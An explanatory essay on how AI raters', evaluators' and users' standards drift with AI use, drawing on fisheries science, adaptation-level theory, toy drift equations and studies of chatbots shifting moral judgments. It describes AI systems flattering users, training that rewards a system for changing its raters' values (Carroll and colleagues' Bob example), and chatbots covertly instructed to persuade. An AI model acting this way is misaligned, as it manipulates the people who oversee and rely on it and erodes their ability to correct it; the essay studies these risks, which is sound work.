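# Shifting baselines: judging AI by standards that AI use has changed

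## What a shifting baseline is and who judges AI

A shifting baseline is a reference point that moves with the thing measured against it, so that gradual change goes unnoticed. The term comes from fisheries science and spread through conservation biology. It applies to artificial intelligence because people decide whether an AI system behaves acceptably by comparing it with what they expect of such systems, and they increasingly form those expectations by using them. If the systems change slowly and expectations follow, people may keep judging them acceptable. The change at issue is value drift, a gradual change in what an AI system, or a group of people, treats as good, acceptable or important.

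Suppose that in 2028 an AI company pays a rater to score chatbot answers, and that she has used chatbots every day for five years. The company asks her whether a new model flatters its users too much. She reads fifty conversations and answers that it does not. She may be right, or she may have stopped noticing flattery after five years of chatbots calling her questions excellent. She can't easily tell which, and the company has even less to go on because it has only her score. Can raters, the specialists who test AI systems, or the public still recognize a drift in values once their own standards have moved?

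### The argument from fisheries

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly published a short essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, about a mistake he saw in his own profession. To decide whether a fish stock is in trouble, a scientist needs to know what a healthy one looks like. Pauly argued that each generation of scientists based its idea of a healthy stock on the stocks it saw at the start of its career. By the time the next generation started work, the stocks had fallen further, and it took the lower level as normal.

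A baseline can shift even when every scientist measures accurately. Suppose a stock loses 40% of its fish during each of three successive careers. Each scientist correctly reports a 40% loss, but the stock has lost 78% overall. The error comes from treating the stock's size at the start of one's own career as normal. It carries over into policy, because a plan to restore the stock to "normal" will aim for a level that an earlier scientist would have called depleted.

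In *Shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston define the syndrome as a gradual change in the accepted norms for the condition of the natural environment, which they attribute to a lack of experience, memory or knowledge of past conditions. Because norms change, people who lose the old baseline revise their view of how many fish there ought to be, as well as misjudging how many there once were.

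Two processes can produce this result. In personal forgetting, someone lives through the change and loses track of how things were before. In generational replacement, the change happens without anyone forgetting, because people who remember the earlier state retire or die and people who never saw it take their places. With generational replacement, a community's older members can still describe the earlier state accurately, at least for a while, but with personal forgetting they will describe it confidently and get it wrong.

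People can also easily see the syndrome where it does not exist. Older people in many walks of life say that things used to be better, sometimes when only the people have changed. Sarah Papworth and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, therefore set two conditions for a true case. The thing itself must have changed, and the changes that people perceive must be consistent with the data on that change. The first condition rules out nostalgia, and the second rules out beliefs unconnected to the record, such as a general gloom about nature that would be the same whether or not the birds had declined. Both conditions must hold before a gap between older and younger observers points to generational replacement, or a person's mistaken belief that the past resembled the present points to personal forgetting.

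The best-known field study predates these conditions but comes close to meeting them. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had declined steeply over about sixty years. The old fishers named five times as many depleted species as the young fishers did, and four times as many depleted fishing sites. The old fishers had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large reef fish, on their best day of fishing as the young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realized that large fish had once been common, even though this was within living memory.

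Some of this gap would appear even if the sea had never changed, because a fisher with forty years at work has had more days to make a record catch than one with five, and more time to see any given site fail. But that difference is unlikely to produce a factor of 25, and the steep decline of the fish is not in dispute. The interviews suggest that the baseline shifted because younger fishers replaced older ones, not because individuals forgot. The old fishers remembered, but their knowledge did not reach the younger ones.

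The same failure appears in a second fishing community, at Arraial do Cabo in Brazil. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that 73% of the older beach-seine fishermen recognized one shark as overexploited, while beginners wrongly believed that it was naturally rare there. Beyond such cases, there is less evidence for shifting baselines than the idea's fame suggests. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* did find the syndrome, using large online questionnaires about ten British bird species, but it also notes how little empirical evidence there was for it.

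Both processes have counterparts in AI. A rater in 2028 who used the chatbots of 2023 may no longer remember how they answered, and a new colleague never used them. The colleague belongs to a later cohort, a group of people who began using or judging AI at about the same time. A new cohort probably forms every few years, whereas a new generation of fishers takes decades.

Papworth's conditions also apply to AI, and they are demanding. Someone has to show that the AI system's behaviour changed, without relying on the people whose standards are in doubt. For fish this is hard but conceptually simple, because one can count them. For flattery one can count compliments per answer, but counting them can't determine how many are too many.

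### Who judges, and how a verdict reaches the system

An evaluator is a specialist who designs or runs tests of an AI system and interprets the results. Some evaluators work for the company that builds the system, others for government institutes or independent organizations. Their verdicts matter mostly before release, when a failure can send the model back for more training or delay its launch. An evaluator testing for flattery must write prompts that tempt the model into it, decide what counts as an instance, and set the rate above which the model fails. Each of these decisions draws on the evaluator's sense of what is normal. The resulting percentage leaves out any behaviour the evaluator no longer thinks of as flattery, even though it looks like an objective measurement.

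Raters score or compare AI outputs, for pay or as volunteers. They do not need to know anything about how the systems work. Their judgments affect the systems more directly than anyone else's because companies train the systems on them.

Human feedback training, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue a piece of writing. The model produces several answers to the same request, and a rater says which are better. After many thousands of such choices, engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a number, higher for answers that raters would tend to prefer. Engineers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher numbers. About 40 contractors supplied the judgments for an early system of this kind at OpenAI,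 described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Long Ouyang and colleagues, 2022). A few dozen people's sense of a good answer can therefore shape what a very large number of users read.

The arithmetic of the reward model has a consequence for shifting baselines. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

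where r is the reward model's number for each answer. Only the difference between the two numbers enters. Add ten to both and the prediction stays the same. A rater's choice between A and B therefore carries no information about whether she thought both excellent or both dreadful.

A reward model preserves the standards that raters had when they made their choices, and the next round of training brings in the standards of the next round of raters. Standards can change quickly between rounds. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), for example, people's ratings of one unchanged research idea rose by 0.44 points between two waves of the experiment.

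Members of the public judge AI by using it or declining to. They complain, cancel subscriptions, recommend one product over another, and vote for politicians who write laws about it. This is the slowest way of judging AI, and it involves the most people. Companies rely on it when they practise iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and correcting the faults that people notice in use. The method depends on users noticing and reporting faults. If they have come to expect a fault, they will not report it, and the lack of complaints will look like success.

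These roles overlap in practice. A rater may ask a chatbot for a recipe at home, and an evaluator may draft test questions with a model much like the one being tested. Evaluators are not outside the process and may well use AI more than anyone, so they may not catch what raters and the public miss.

### Threshold, scrutiny and criteria

To say that a judge's standards have moved is to say too little, because at least three different things can move.

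The threshold is how good an output must be before the judge accepts it. In 2023 the rater would have failed any answer with more than one compliment, but now she passes answers with three. She still notices each compliment and counts it as a fault, so only her threshold has changed.

Scrutiny is how closely the judge looks, and so how many flaws she notices. Suppose she still allows only one compliment per answer, but now skims the opening line, as people skim "Dear Sir" in a letter. An answer with three compliments, two of them in the opening line, passes because she notices only one.

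Criteria are the qualities the judge cares about and the weight she gives to each. Here she reads every line, sees all three compliments, and likes them. She now considers praise part of a helpful answer, and marks down the answer that goes straight to the point as cold. Similarly, as the large predators disappeared at Arraial do Cabo, fishermen turned to other species, and fish that earlier crews had ignored or used as bait became main targets. The crews had changed their minds about which fish were worth catching, rather than settling for fewer of the old ones.

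In all three cases the company receives the same report: the model does not flatter too much.

What the company can learn from the rater depends on whether it asks her for absolute or relative verdicts. An absolute verdict judges one output against a standard she has in mind, such as "acceptable" or "7 out of 10". A relative verdict says which of two outputs, seen together, is better. For example, she might score answers out of ten for accuracy and warmth, with accuracy given 70% of the weight. Answer A scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, for a total of 6.8. Answer B scores 5 and 9, for a total of 6.2. With a pass mark of 6.5, A passes and B fails. Both pass if she lowers the mark to 6, and both fail if she raises it to 7. Moving the threshold changes her absolute verdicts but not her relative one, because A's total is still higher than B's.

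If the pass mark stays where it was but the weights drift to half and half, A scores 6.0 and B scores 7.0. Both absolute verdicts flip, and so does the relative one. Training on her choices will now push the model towards warmer, less accurate answers like B.

A lapse in scrutiny can also reverse the order. If B's low mark for accuracy depends on errors that she finds only by reading carefully, she may give it 8 on a day when she reads less carefully, and at the old weights B then wins by 8.3 to 6.8. If someone shows her the errors, she will welcome the correction and lower the mark, because she still cares about accuracy as much as she did. If her threshold has moved instead, she can at least see that she has grown lenient when someone reminds her of what she used to reject.

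A change in criteria can't be corrected by pointing out what the rater missed. If she is shown the three compliments, she will reply that she saw them and that they are good. By her current criteria she has made no mistake, and she might even be right, since people do sometimes learn that they had been giving weight to the wrong things. This matters most when the question is about values, because a person's criteria for judging an AI system are her own values applied to that system. When those criteria change, the judge has undergone value drift, and if the system has changed in the same direction, comparing it with her criteria won't reveal the drift.

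People can become harder or easier to please without any change in their values. Psychologists have long known that even judgments of size, weight or brightness depend on what the observer has recently encountered (adaptation-level theory is the classic account). Most of the verdicts people give on AI concern general quality, such as which of two answers is better or how good a single answer is. A rater may prefer an answer because it is correct, because it is longer or because it agrees with her, and her click doesn't show which. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots, increasingly chose "both are bad" for models that had not changed. But the votes don't include reasons, and the voters may have wanted better code. To learn anything about values from such a verdict,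 we need to know that the judge was responding to something like honesty, fairness or respect for the user's own decisions.

Raters' values can still shape an AI system when they are asked to judge only quality, because a reward model learns whatever predicts their choices. If raters who believe they are judging quality slightly favour answers that praise them, training will make the AI system more inclined to praise, even though nobody was asked whether it should.

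## Why a judge who adapts can miss slow drift

Even a careful rater can stop noticing flattery, because people usually judge things by comparison with what they are used to. The psychologist Harry Helson gave the classic account of this habit in *Adaptation-Level Theory* (1964). He proposed that people judge a weight or a light against an internal neutral point, the adaptation level. Anything above that level seems heavy or bright, and anything below it seems light or dim. Helson computed the level as a weighted average, on a logarithmic scale, of the things a person is judging, their background and the lasting effects of earlier experience. If someone has been lifting weights of 200 and 800 grams, and her level depends equally on those two and on nothing else, 400 grams will feel neither heavy nor light to her. After she has lifted heavier weights for a while, the same 400 grams will feel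 light.

Extended from weights to values, the argument runs like this:

1. People judge an AI system's behaviour by its distance from a reference they carry in their heads.
2. That reference pools their recent experience, so it moves when the experience changes.
3. For people who use AI heavily, the behaviour of AI systems makes up much of the relevant experience.
4. People object only when the gap between behaviour and reference passes some threshold.
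5. The system's values change slowly compared with the speed at which the reference moves.

So the gap can stay too small for the judge to object to for as long as the drift continues, however far the system moves. Helson's theory supports the claims about the reference, but he was writing mainly about perception, and a person's sense of what is honest may not shift as easily as her sense of what is heavy. The claim about relative speeds is easier to examine with numbers.

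### A worked illustration

The following model is an illustration and not a published result. Its numbers serve only to keep the arithmetic easy. Let v be the position of a system's values on some scale, such as its readiness to flatter, and let w be the judge's reference on the same scale. Both start at zero. The system drifts at a constant rate c, and the reference moves towards the system at a speed proportional to the gap between them:

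dv/dt = c

dw/dt = k(v − w)

The number k describes how quickly the judge adapts. At first the gap between the system and the reference is small, so the reference hardly moves and the gap grows. As it grows, the reference speeds up until it moves almost as fast as the system, and the gap levels off at c/k. At time t, the gap is (c/k)(1 − exp(−kt)).

Suppose the drift is 1 unit a year, k is 0.5 a year, and a judge raises the alarm when she perceives a gap of 3 units.

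| Years | System's distance from its start | Judge's reference | Gap she perceives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.16 | 1.84 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.01 | 1.99 |

The gap she perceives never passes 2, so she never raises the alarm, even though the system is 10 units from where it began after ten years. In effect, she is comparing today's system with the system of two years ago. A judge whose reference stayed at zero would raise the alarm in year 3.

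By contrast, if the system jumps by 4 units overnight, she perceives the whole jump and objects at once, much as users objected within days to an unusually flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. If nobody reverses the jump, she stops objecting after about seven months, when the gap she perceives falls below her alarm level. After about 1.4 years, the gap has shrunk to 2 units.

With these settings, she catches a steady drift only if it exceeds 1.5 units a year, which is k multiplied by her alarm level. Faster AI progress could therefore make drift easier to notice. If the rate doubles to 2 units a year and she adapts no faster than before, the gap rises towards 4, and she raises the alarm after about 2.8 years. By then the system has moved 5.5 units, and a judge with a fixed reference would have objected after 1.5 years. But how much people adapt may depend on how many conversations they have,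 rather than how many years pass. If faster progress also brings heavier use, and k doubles along with the drift, the gap levels off at 2 again, and the system moves 20 units in ten years without her raising the alarm.

### What iterative deployment assumes about its judges

So far the judge has only watched. Under iterative deployment her complaints should push the system back, which adds a term to the first equation:

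dv/dt = b − a(v − w)

dw/dt = k(v − w)

Here b is a steady push away from the starting point. It might come from a commercial interest in answers that keep people chatting. The number a is how strongly the company corrects the system for each unit of fault the judge perceives.

With b = 1, a = 1.5 and k = 0.5, the gap settles at b/(a + k) = 0.5. At that gap, the correction cancels 0.75 of the yearly push, so the system still drifts by 0.25 a year. The judge's reference moves at the same rate, so the gap stays constant while both drift without limit. If the judge does not adapt at all (k = 0), the gap settles at 0.67, the correction cancels the whole push, and the drift stops.

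The company would find it hard to tell these two cases apart, and user complaints would mislead it. Users perceive a smaller fault when they are adapting (0.5) than when they are not (0.67), so they complain less in the case where the system never stops drifting. Correcting twice as hard, by raising a from 1.5 to 3, slows the joint drift from 0.25 to 0.14 a year but does not end it.

Iterative deployment is still useful, since without correction the same system would drift a full unit a year. But it can hold a system in place only if its judges' standards stay fixed, or at least don't follow the system. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of current alignment methods in general, which it says treat human feedback as a "non-influenceable oracle".

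If faster progress doubles the push, and more frequent releases let the company correct twice as strongly, the joint drift rises only from 0.25 to 0.29 a year. If judges also adapt twice as fast, the whole process runs twice as fast and the drift reaches 0.5 a year.

The loop also depends on a shift in the judge's criteria, not only in her threshold. The equations include this shift, because in them she wants the system back at her current reference. If only her threshold had moved, her relative verdicts would stay the same, and training on them would keep pulling the system towards its old position. The drift would then stop at 0.67 however lenient her pass mark became. Training on relative verdicts therefore protects against judges who have become easier to satisfy, but not against judges who have come to like the fault.

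If an AI system and its judges drifted together for a long time, a company looking back would find a satisfactory report for every release and a system far from where it started. That record alone would not prove that the judges had adapted, because the same pattern can arise by chance with no human judge involved. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes how this can happen when a program proposes several changes to an AI system, tests them, and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current version. Suppose every proposed change does slight harm. Test scores are noisy, so a harmful change sometimes scores well by luck and the program accepts it. Each accepted change then appears to be a gain, while performance on separate tests declines.

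### Systems that move their judges

In the illustration, the judge's reference trails behind the system, but training doesn't reward the system for moving it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what happens when training does reward that.

Carroll and colleagues start with the Markov decision process, the standard description of an AI system's task. It lists the states the world can be in, the actions open to the system, the chance that each action leads to each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. Training searches for the behaviour with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how she evaluates a step, such as her preferences, beliefs or emotions. The system's actions can change that state, and each cognitive state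 has its own reward function. A step that scores badly under her original reward function may therefore score well after she has changed, and whoever designs the training has to choose which score to use.

Their main example is a man called Bob and a system that can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob scores the conspiracy material at −100 in his natural state and at +100 once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist. If training adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, the system loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on every later one. Over three or more steps, the policy with the highest total is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

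Using only Bob's original scores is safer if the company recorded them before anyone influenced him. If he was already a conspiracy theorist by then, the policy that does best by those scores keeps him one and pulls him back if he ever recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They add that periodically retraining on fresh feedback may not undo it, because the converted Bob will ask for more of the same. This closely resembles the case of the rater whose new verdicts confirm what earlier training did to her.

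Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose scores should count. Each either rewarded influence that people might not want or made the system too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious rule allows a policy only if every version of the person that could arise likes it at least as much as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes. The researchers interpret ordinary human feedback training as close to a rule that counts only the person's final state. Raters choose between answers after reading them, so an answer that changes a rater's mind benefits from that change.

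These toy examples prove that training can reward influence. They don't prove that any chatbot has changed its raters' values, although Carroll and colleagues note that one would expect to see sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of telling people what they want to hear. The examples also assume that the designers know each version of the person perfectly, and the negative result is stronger because the difficulty remains even then. The incentive to influence raters adds to the danger of drift, but drift can happen without it. Even if a company removed that incentive from training altogether, its raters could still adapt to what they see.

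Qiu and colleagues attribute the problem to misplaced trust. In their formal model, a group of people and one language model try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person repeatedly takes noisy measurements of it. The language model combines everyone's current beliefs and broadcasts the result. People treat the broadcast as independent evidence even though their own beliefs went into it, so they count their own evidence twice. The language model then combines and broadcasts these overconfident beliefs, and people's confidence grows with each round.

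Whether the group recovers depends on the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where N is the number of participants including the language model, λ₁ is the weight the model gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the model's broadcast. If the product is at most 1, everyone converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, they almost surely never do, even though accurate measurements keep arriving. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 whenever both weights exceed 0.1. It does not automatically exceed 1 for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to give each member's opinion less weight as a group grows.

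They also ran simulations in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 agents with opinions on a disputed question and an "authority" that the agents repeatedly consulted. The authority knew only what the agents believed. The simulations covered four questions, including whether population decline is good for future generations, and on all four the agents' varied opinions collapsed towards one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the agents to consult the authority and set how much the agents trusted it.

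Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. By their main measure, variety turned downward at each of the three switches to a newer model version that they could test. The trend over the whole period was mixed, falling in conversations with GPT-4 and rising in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six of their measures suggested a loss of variety after version changes, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The link to standards is also indirect, because a narrower range of topics in people's messages doesn't show what they would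 accept from a chatbot.

One person's long use of a single chatbot may also produce drift. In *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, Yao (2026) uses "drift" to mean that the chatbot's answers depend less and less on what the user has just written and more on their earlier exchanges, which is narrower than a change in values. The chatbot infers what the user wants beyond her literal words, and these inferences stay in the conversation and shape later ones. In Yao's example, a user says repeatedly that she is tired and does not want to finish a report. The chatbot has gathered from earlier exchanges that she fears for her job, and it treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write the report. She gives in, finishes it, and thanks the chatbot.

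Yao's central claim is that the experience improves while this happens. The chatbot seems to understand her, so she corrects it less, excuses its mistakes to keep the conversation pleasant, and stops checking its answers against other systems. In the worked illustration, this means a falls. If it drops from 1.5 to 0.5, the joint drift doubles to 0.5 a year. The gap that users perceive also doubles, but they respond to it only a third as strongly, so the total correction shrinks by a third.

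Yao bases the framework on observation and says that no controlled experiment has tested it. Its boldest claim, that drift can slow but never reverse unless the user ends or clears the conversation, is a prediction. People also correct a chatbot less when it has improved, so fewer corrections don't necessarily indicate drift. To tell drift from improvement, someone outside the conversation would have to check whether the later answers still did what the user asked.

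### How far people really adapt

Experiments show that people's standards can shift with recent experience within an hour or so, and not only when they judge weights and lights. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some participants, that share then fell in steps to 6%. As blue dots became rare, these participants began to call some dots blue that they had earlier rejected. The judgments of participants whose share stayed at half did not change.

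Levari and colleagues tried to prevent the effect by telling participants that blue dots would become rarer, asking them to answer consistently, and offering $10 to the five most consistent. The effect persisted, though the money weakened it. It also appeared in judgments of faces, where neutral ones began to look threatening once threatening ones were rare. In another study, participants playing members of a research ethics board read 240 study proposals and rejected more of the ambiguous ones when clearly unethical proposals became rare.

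These people became stricter as things got better, but the same process in reverse would produce a judge who misses a decline. In another experiment, Levari and colleagues raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, and participants called fewer shades blue. By analogy, raters who see more and more flattering answers would become less likely to call any given answer flattering. However, that experiment tested only 22 Harvard students looking at dots. The experiments with faces and research proposals only made the bad cases rarer, so they don't show whether people who see more unethical proposals grow more tolerant of them.

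Another version, with 37 students, compared a gradual fall in blue dots with an abrupt one. Both groups ended up with about the same idea of blue. Similarly, in the worked illustration, a judge who has had time to adapt ends up with the same standard whether the system changed in one jump or in small steps. The pace of change affects whether she objects along the way, but the experiment did not ask participants whether they had noticed the change.

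Rarity does not always make people stricter. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in baggage scans, people report fewer targets when targets are rare, and so miss more of those present. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift of this kind, though signs of publication bias suggest that the true shift is smaller. People demanded more evidence before reporting a target, but were no worse at telling targets from other objects. The shift was larger in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right.

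That detail helps to reconcile the two findings. In a sorting task like the one with the dots, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that a rare category widened when people received no feedback and narrowed when they did. Feedback may work by teaching people that "no" is nearly always the right answer. An evaluator who searches thousands of transcripts for a rare and dangerous behaviour, and soon learns the truth about each, may be in the same position as the baggage screener. A rater asked whether a chatbot flatters too much seldom learns the right answer, so the experiments without feedback are a better guide to her judgments. Even without feedback, though, the category does not always widen. Caruso and colleagues report that in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, where people sorted cancerous blood cells from normal ones, neither novices nor experts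 shifted significantly when they had no feedback.

Adaptation may also be partial. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* found that people's idea of mental illness widened as recognizable symptoms became rarer, but the effects were small. If a judge's reference follows 90% of the system's movement and the other 10% stays anchored to where the system began, then with a drift of 1 unit a year she raises the alarm after about twelve years. A judge who adapted completely never would. If her reference follows only half of the movement, she raises the alarm after a little more than four years, not much later than a fixed judge. Helson's theory allows for such an anchor in the residue of earlier experience. Slow drift can therefore go unnoticed forever only if adaptation is complete, but even partial adaptation delays detection. Turnover among raters weakens the anchor, because a rater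 who starts in year ten anchors to the system as it is that year.

Judges also differ in how much AI they use. Someone who uses it rarely might adapt at 0.1 a year instead of 0.5, and in the worked illustration she would raise the alarm after 3.6 years. A company that heard from people like her would learn of the drift long before its regular raters reported anything. But she sees fewer answers, so she complains less often, and she is the kind of person a company is least likely to hire as an evaluator. Experience may even change which way standards move. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were more ready to report a fracture when fractures were common, and novices were more ready when they were rare. The evidence for that reversal is thin (p = 0.04), but it is a reason not to assume that volunteers and trained evaluators adapt alike.

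Finally, a judge's reference point can rise. The Chatbot Arena voters who became harsher on unchanged models had presumably got used to better ones. If AI systems became more honest for several years, people would likewise become less tolerant of dishonesty, and a return to the old level would seem to them like a sharp decline. In the worked illustration, a judge who has fully adapted to an improvement of 4 units raises the alarm if a new release loses all of it at once, but not if the system loses it at 1 unit a year.

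## Experiments on whether chatbots change people's moral judgments

In the worked illustration, the judge's reference moved towards whatever system she used because the equations made it. Real people may not behave this way on moral questions. Someone might get used to a chatbot's tone within a week and still keep her views about honesty. Several research groups have tested this by asking people a question, letting them talk to a chatbot or look at an AI system's output, and then asking again. People's answers usually change, but it is harder to say how much of the change the AI system caused and how long it lasts.

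### A chatbot told to persuade

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of about 23. In each of eight rounds, participants read a short scenario, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. They rated it from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated it again. In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and was instructed to change the participant's rating. In the other four, a different chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios once more.

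The first rating determined which way the chatbot pushed. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot raised mitigating factors, such as pressure on the wrongdoer or harm that could still be put right. If it was below 5, the chatbot emphasized foreseeable harm and alternatives the wrongdoer had neglected. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. The chatbot had instructions to rely mainly on questions and never reveal the direction.

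| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed towards leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot pushed towards strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These averages come from the 26 people who had scenarios pushed in both directions. All 47 who returned had at least one scenario pushed towards leniency, and for them the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81.

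Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but their tests don't support this, because the differences between the second and third ratings are no larger than chance would produce. Teng and colleagues also report two different effect sizes for what seems to be the same two-week change, 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the results, so the raw ratings are safer to rely on.

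A more serious problem is that the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which is how they would probably have moved anyway. Any single rating combines a fairly stable opinion with the mood of the moment. Suppose a participant would give the manager a 6 on average if she rated him on many days. If she gives him an 8 today, her next rating will probably be lower, whatever she does in between. Low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. This effect is called regression to the mean.

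The neutral conversations in the table can't rule this out. They mix scenarios that people first rated high with scenarios they first rated low, so the falls and rises cancel out and the average stays near 5.4 whether or not individual ratings regress toward the mean.

The same flaw affects the study's overall measure, a "persuasion index" that divides the change in a rating by the first rating. In the persuasion rounds, a change counts as positive if it goes the way the chatbot pushed, but in the neutral rounds, every rise counts as positive and every fall as negative. If two ratings drift towards the middle, one from 7 to 6 and the other from 3 to 4, their average index is 0.24 in the persuasion rounds and 0.10 in the neutral ones, although the ratings have moved in the same way.

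Teng and colleagues addressed this problem in their supplement. They split the neutral-round scenarios by whether people first rated them above or below 5. After five minutes, the ratings in neither group had changed significantly, but the ratings the chatbot was meant to change had. This is decent evidence of an immediate effect, although the result for leniency is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

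This evidence still isn't conclusive. People who have just spent five minutes discussing cats and dogs can easily repeat the number they gave before, while people who have discussed the manager have had to think about him again. That alone might bring them back towards their usual opinion, whichever way the chatbot argued. A third chatbot that discussed the scenario without taking a side would have helped to separate the effect of thinking about it again from the effect of the chatbot's argument.

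The two-week result for leniency is weaker than the title suggests. Over the two weeks, the neutral-round ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly (p = 0.005), while those the chatbot had pushed down held roughly steady. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that persuasion lasted, but it suggests that the gap between the two groups was closing. To show that the effect lasted, they would need to compare the groups' total change from the first rating to the last, but the supplement includes only comparisons of the first rating with the second and the second with the third. The shift towards strictness looks more reliable, because it was larger to begin with and any closing of the gap could be due to chance, but few people contributed to that comparison.

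Teng and colleagues also report that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. They infer this from participants rating the persuading chatbot and the neutral one as about equally likable and convincing. But participants could have found the persuading chatbot likable and convincing while knowing that it was trying to change their minds, and nobody asked them whether it had been. Since they rated the same scenario immediately before and after discussing it, some could have guessed, and a few may have changed their rating to be obliging.

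It is also unclear whether anything as deep as a value changed. The researchers chose the eight scenarios because a pilot group had rated them near the middle of the scale and was not very confident in those ratings. Opinion should be easiest to shift in such cases. When the chatbot pushed for leniency, participants called the conduct less immoral but wanted about as much punishment for it as before.

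### Choosing the direction by lot

Randomly choosing which way to push each person's judgments rules out regression to the mean as a rival explanation. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. (This is not the Lyu who studied the sorting task.) They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned deontologically, holding that some rules apply whatever the consequences, and the other was utilitarian, favouring whatever produced the most well-being overall.

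In the first of their two studies, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas three times. The first time, they worked alone. A week later, each person discussed all 20 with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, and gave a verdict after each discussion. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone would do more good than it prevented, so the two moral theories disagree. In the other ten, a similar harm would achieve too little to justify it, and both theories reject it. A method called process dissociation uses the difference to give each person two scores. Let C be the share of harms she rejects when the theories agree, and I the share she rejects when they conflict. Then

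U = C − I

D = I / (1 − U)

where U measures her utilitarian inclination and D her deontological one. Someone who rejects nine of the ten harms in the first case and six of the ten in the second has a U of 0.3 and a D of about 0.86. The method separates a person who cares little about consequences from one who cares about them a good deal but also objects strongly to doing harm. A simple count of "utilitarian" answers would confuse the two.

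On a standardized version of these scores, where the spread between people is roughly 1, the 60 people who talked to the deontological chatbot rose from −0.23 to 0.60 on the deontological score and were at 0.37 two weeks later. The 64 who talked to the utilitarian chatbot rose from −0.24 to 0.60 on the utilitarian score and were at 0.44 two weeks later. In each group the other score did not change significantly.

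Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, divides the difference between two groups by the spread within them. Just after the conversations, d was 0.90 for the deontological score and 0.98 for the utilitarian score. Two weeks later, it was 0.53 and 0.73. These are large effects for one session with a chatbot. The two groups in the first study started with similar scores and differed only in which chatbot they talked to, so the study could establish cause without a group that had no chatbot.

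After two weeks, people had kept about 72% of the deontological shift and 81% of the utilitarian one. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the utilitarian shift is more durable, because only the deontological shift declined by a statistically significant amount. But the declines were 0.16 and 0.23, which are too close to support that conclusion without a direct test of the difference.

They also take the persistence as a sign that people had "internalized" the arguments. That may be so, but the final wave used the same 20 dilemmas. A participant who had decided with the chatbot's help that it was wrong to sacrifice one particular person could have remembered the verdict without adopting any principle behind it. Twenty new dilemmas in the final wave would have been a better test.

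In the second study, Lyu and colleagues did test people on new material, though in the same session. They assigned 274 Americans to the deontological chatbot, the utilitarian chatbot or no chatbot, and then asked them about 11 proposed policies. Policy had not come up in the conversations. Compared with the no-chatbot group, people who talked to the deontological chatbot scored higher on deontology (d = 0.77) and lower on utilitarianism (d = −0.75). The utilitarian chatbot raised the utilitarianism score (d = 0.67) but did not change the deontology score.

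The policy results are indirect effects, which the researchers calculated by multiplying how much the chatbot raised a score by how strongly that score was associated with support for a policy. For the deontological chatbot, the indirect effect was negative for all 11 policies and significant for 10, and it was significant for all 11 when the question was how people would vote. On a seven-point agreement scale, the indirect effect was −0.52 for abortion rights and −0.44 for compulsory vaccination. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effect on any policy.

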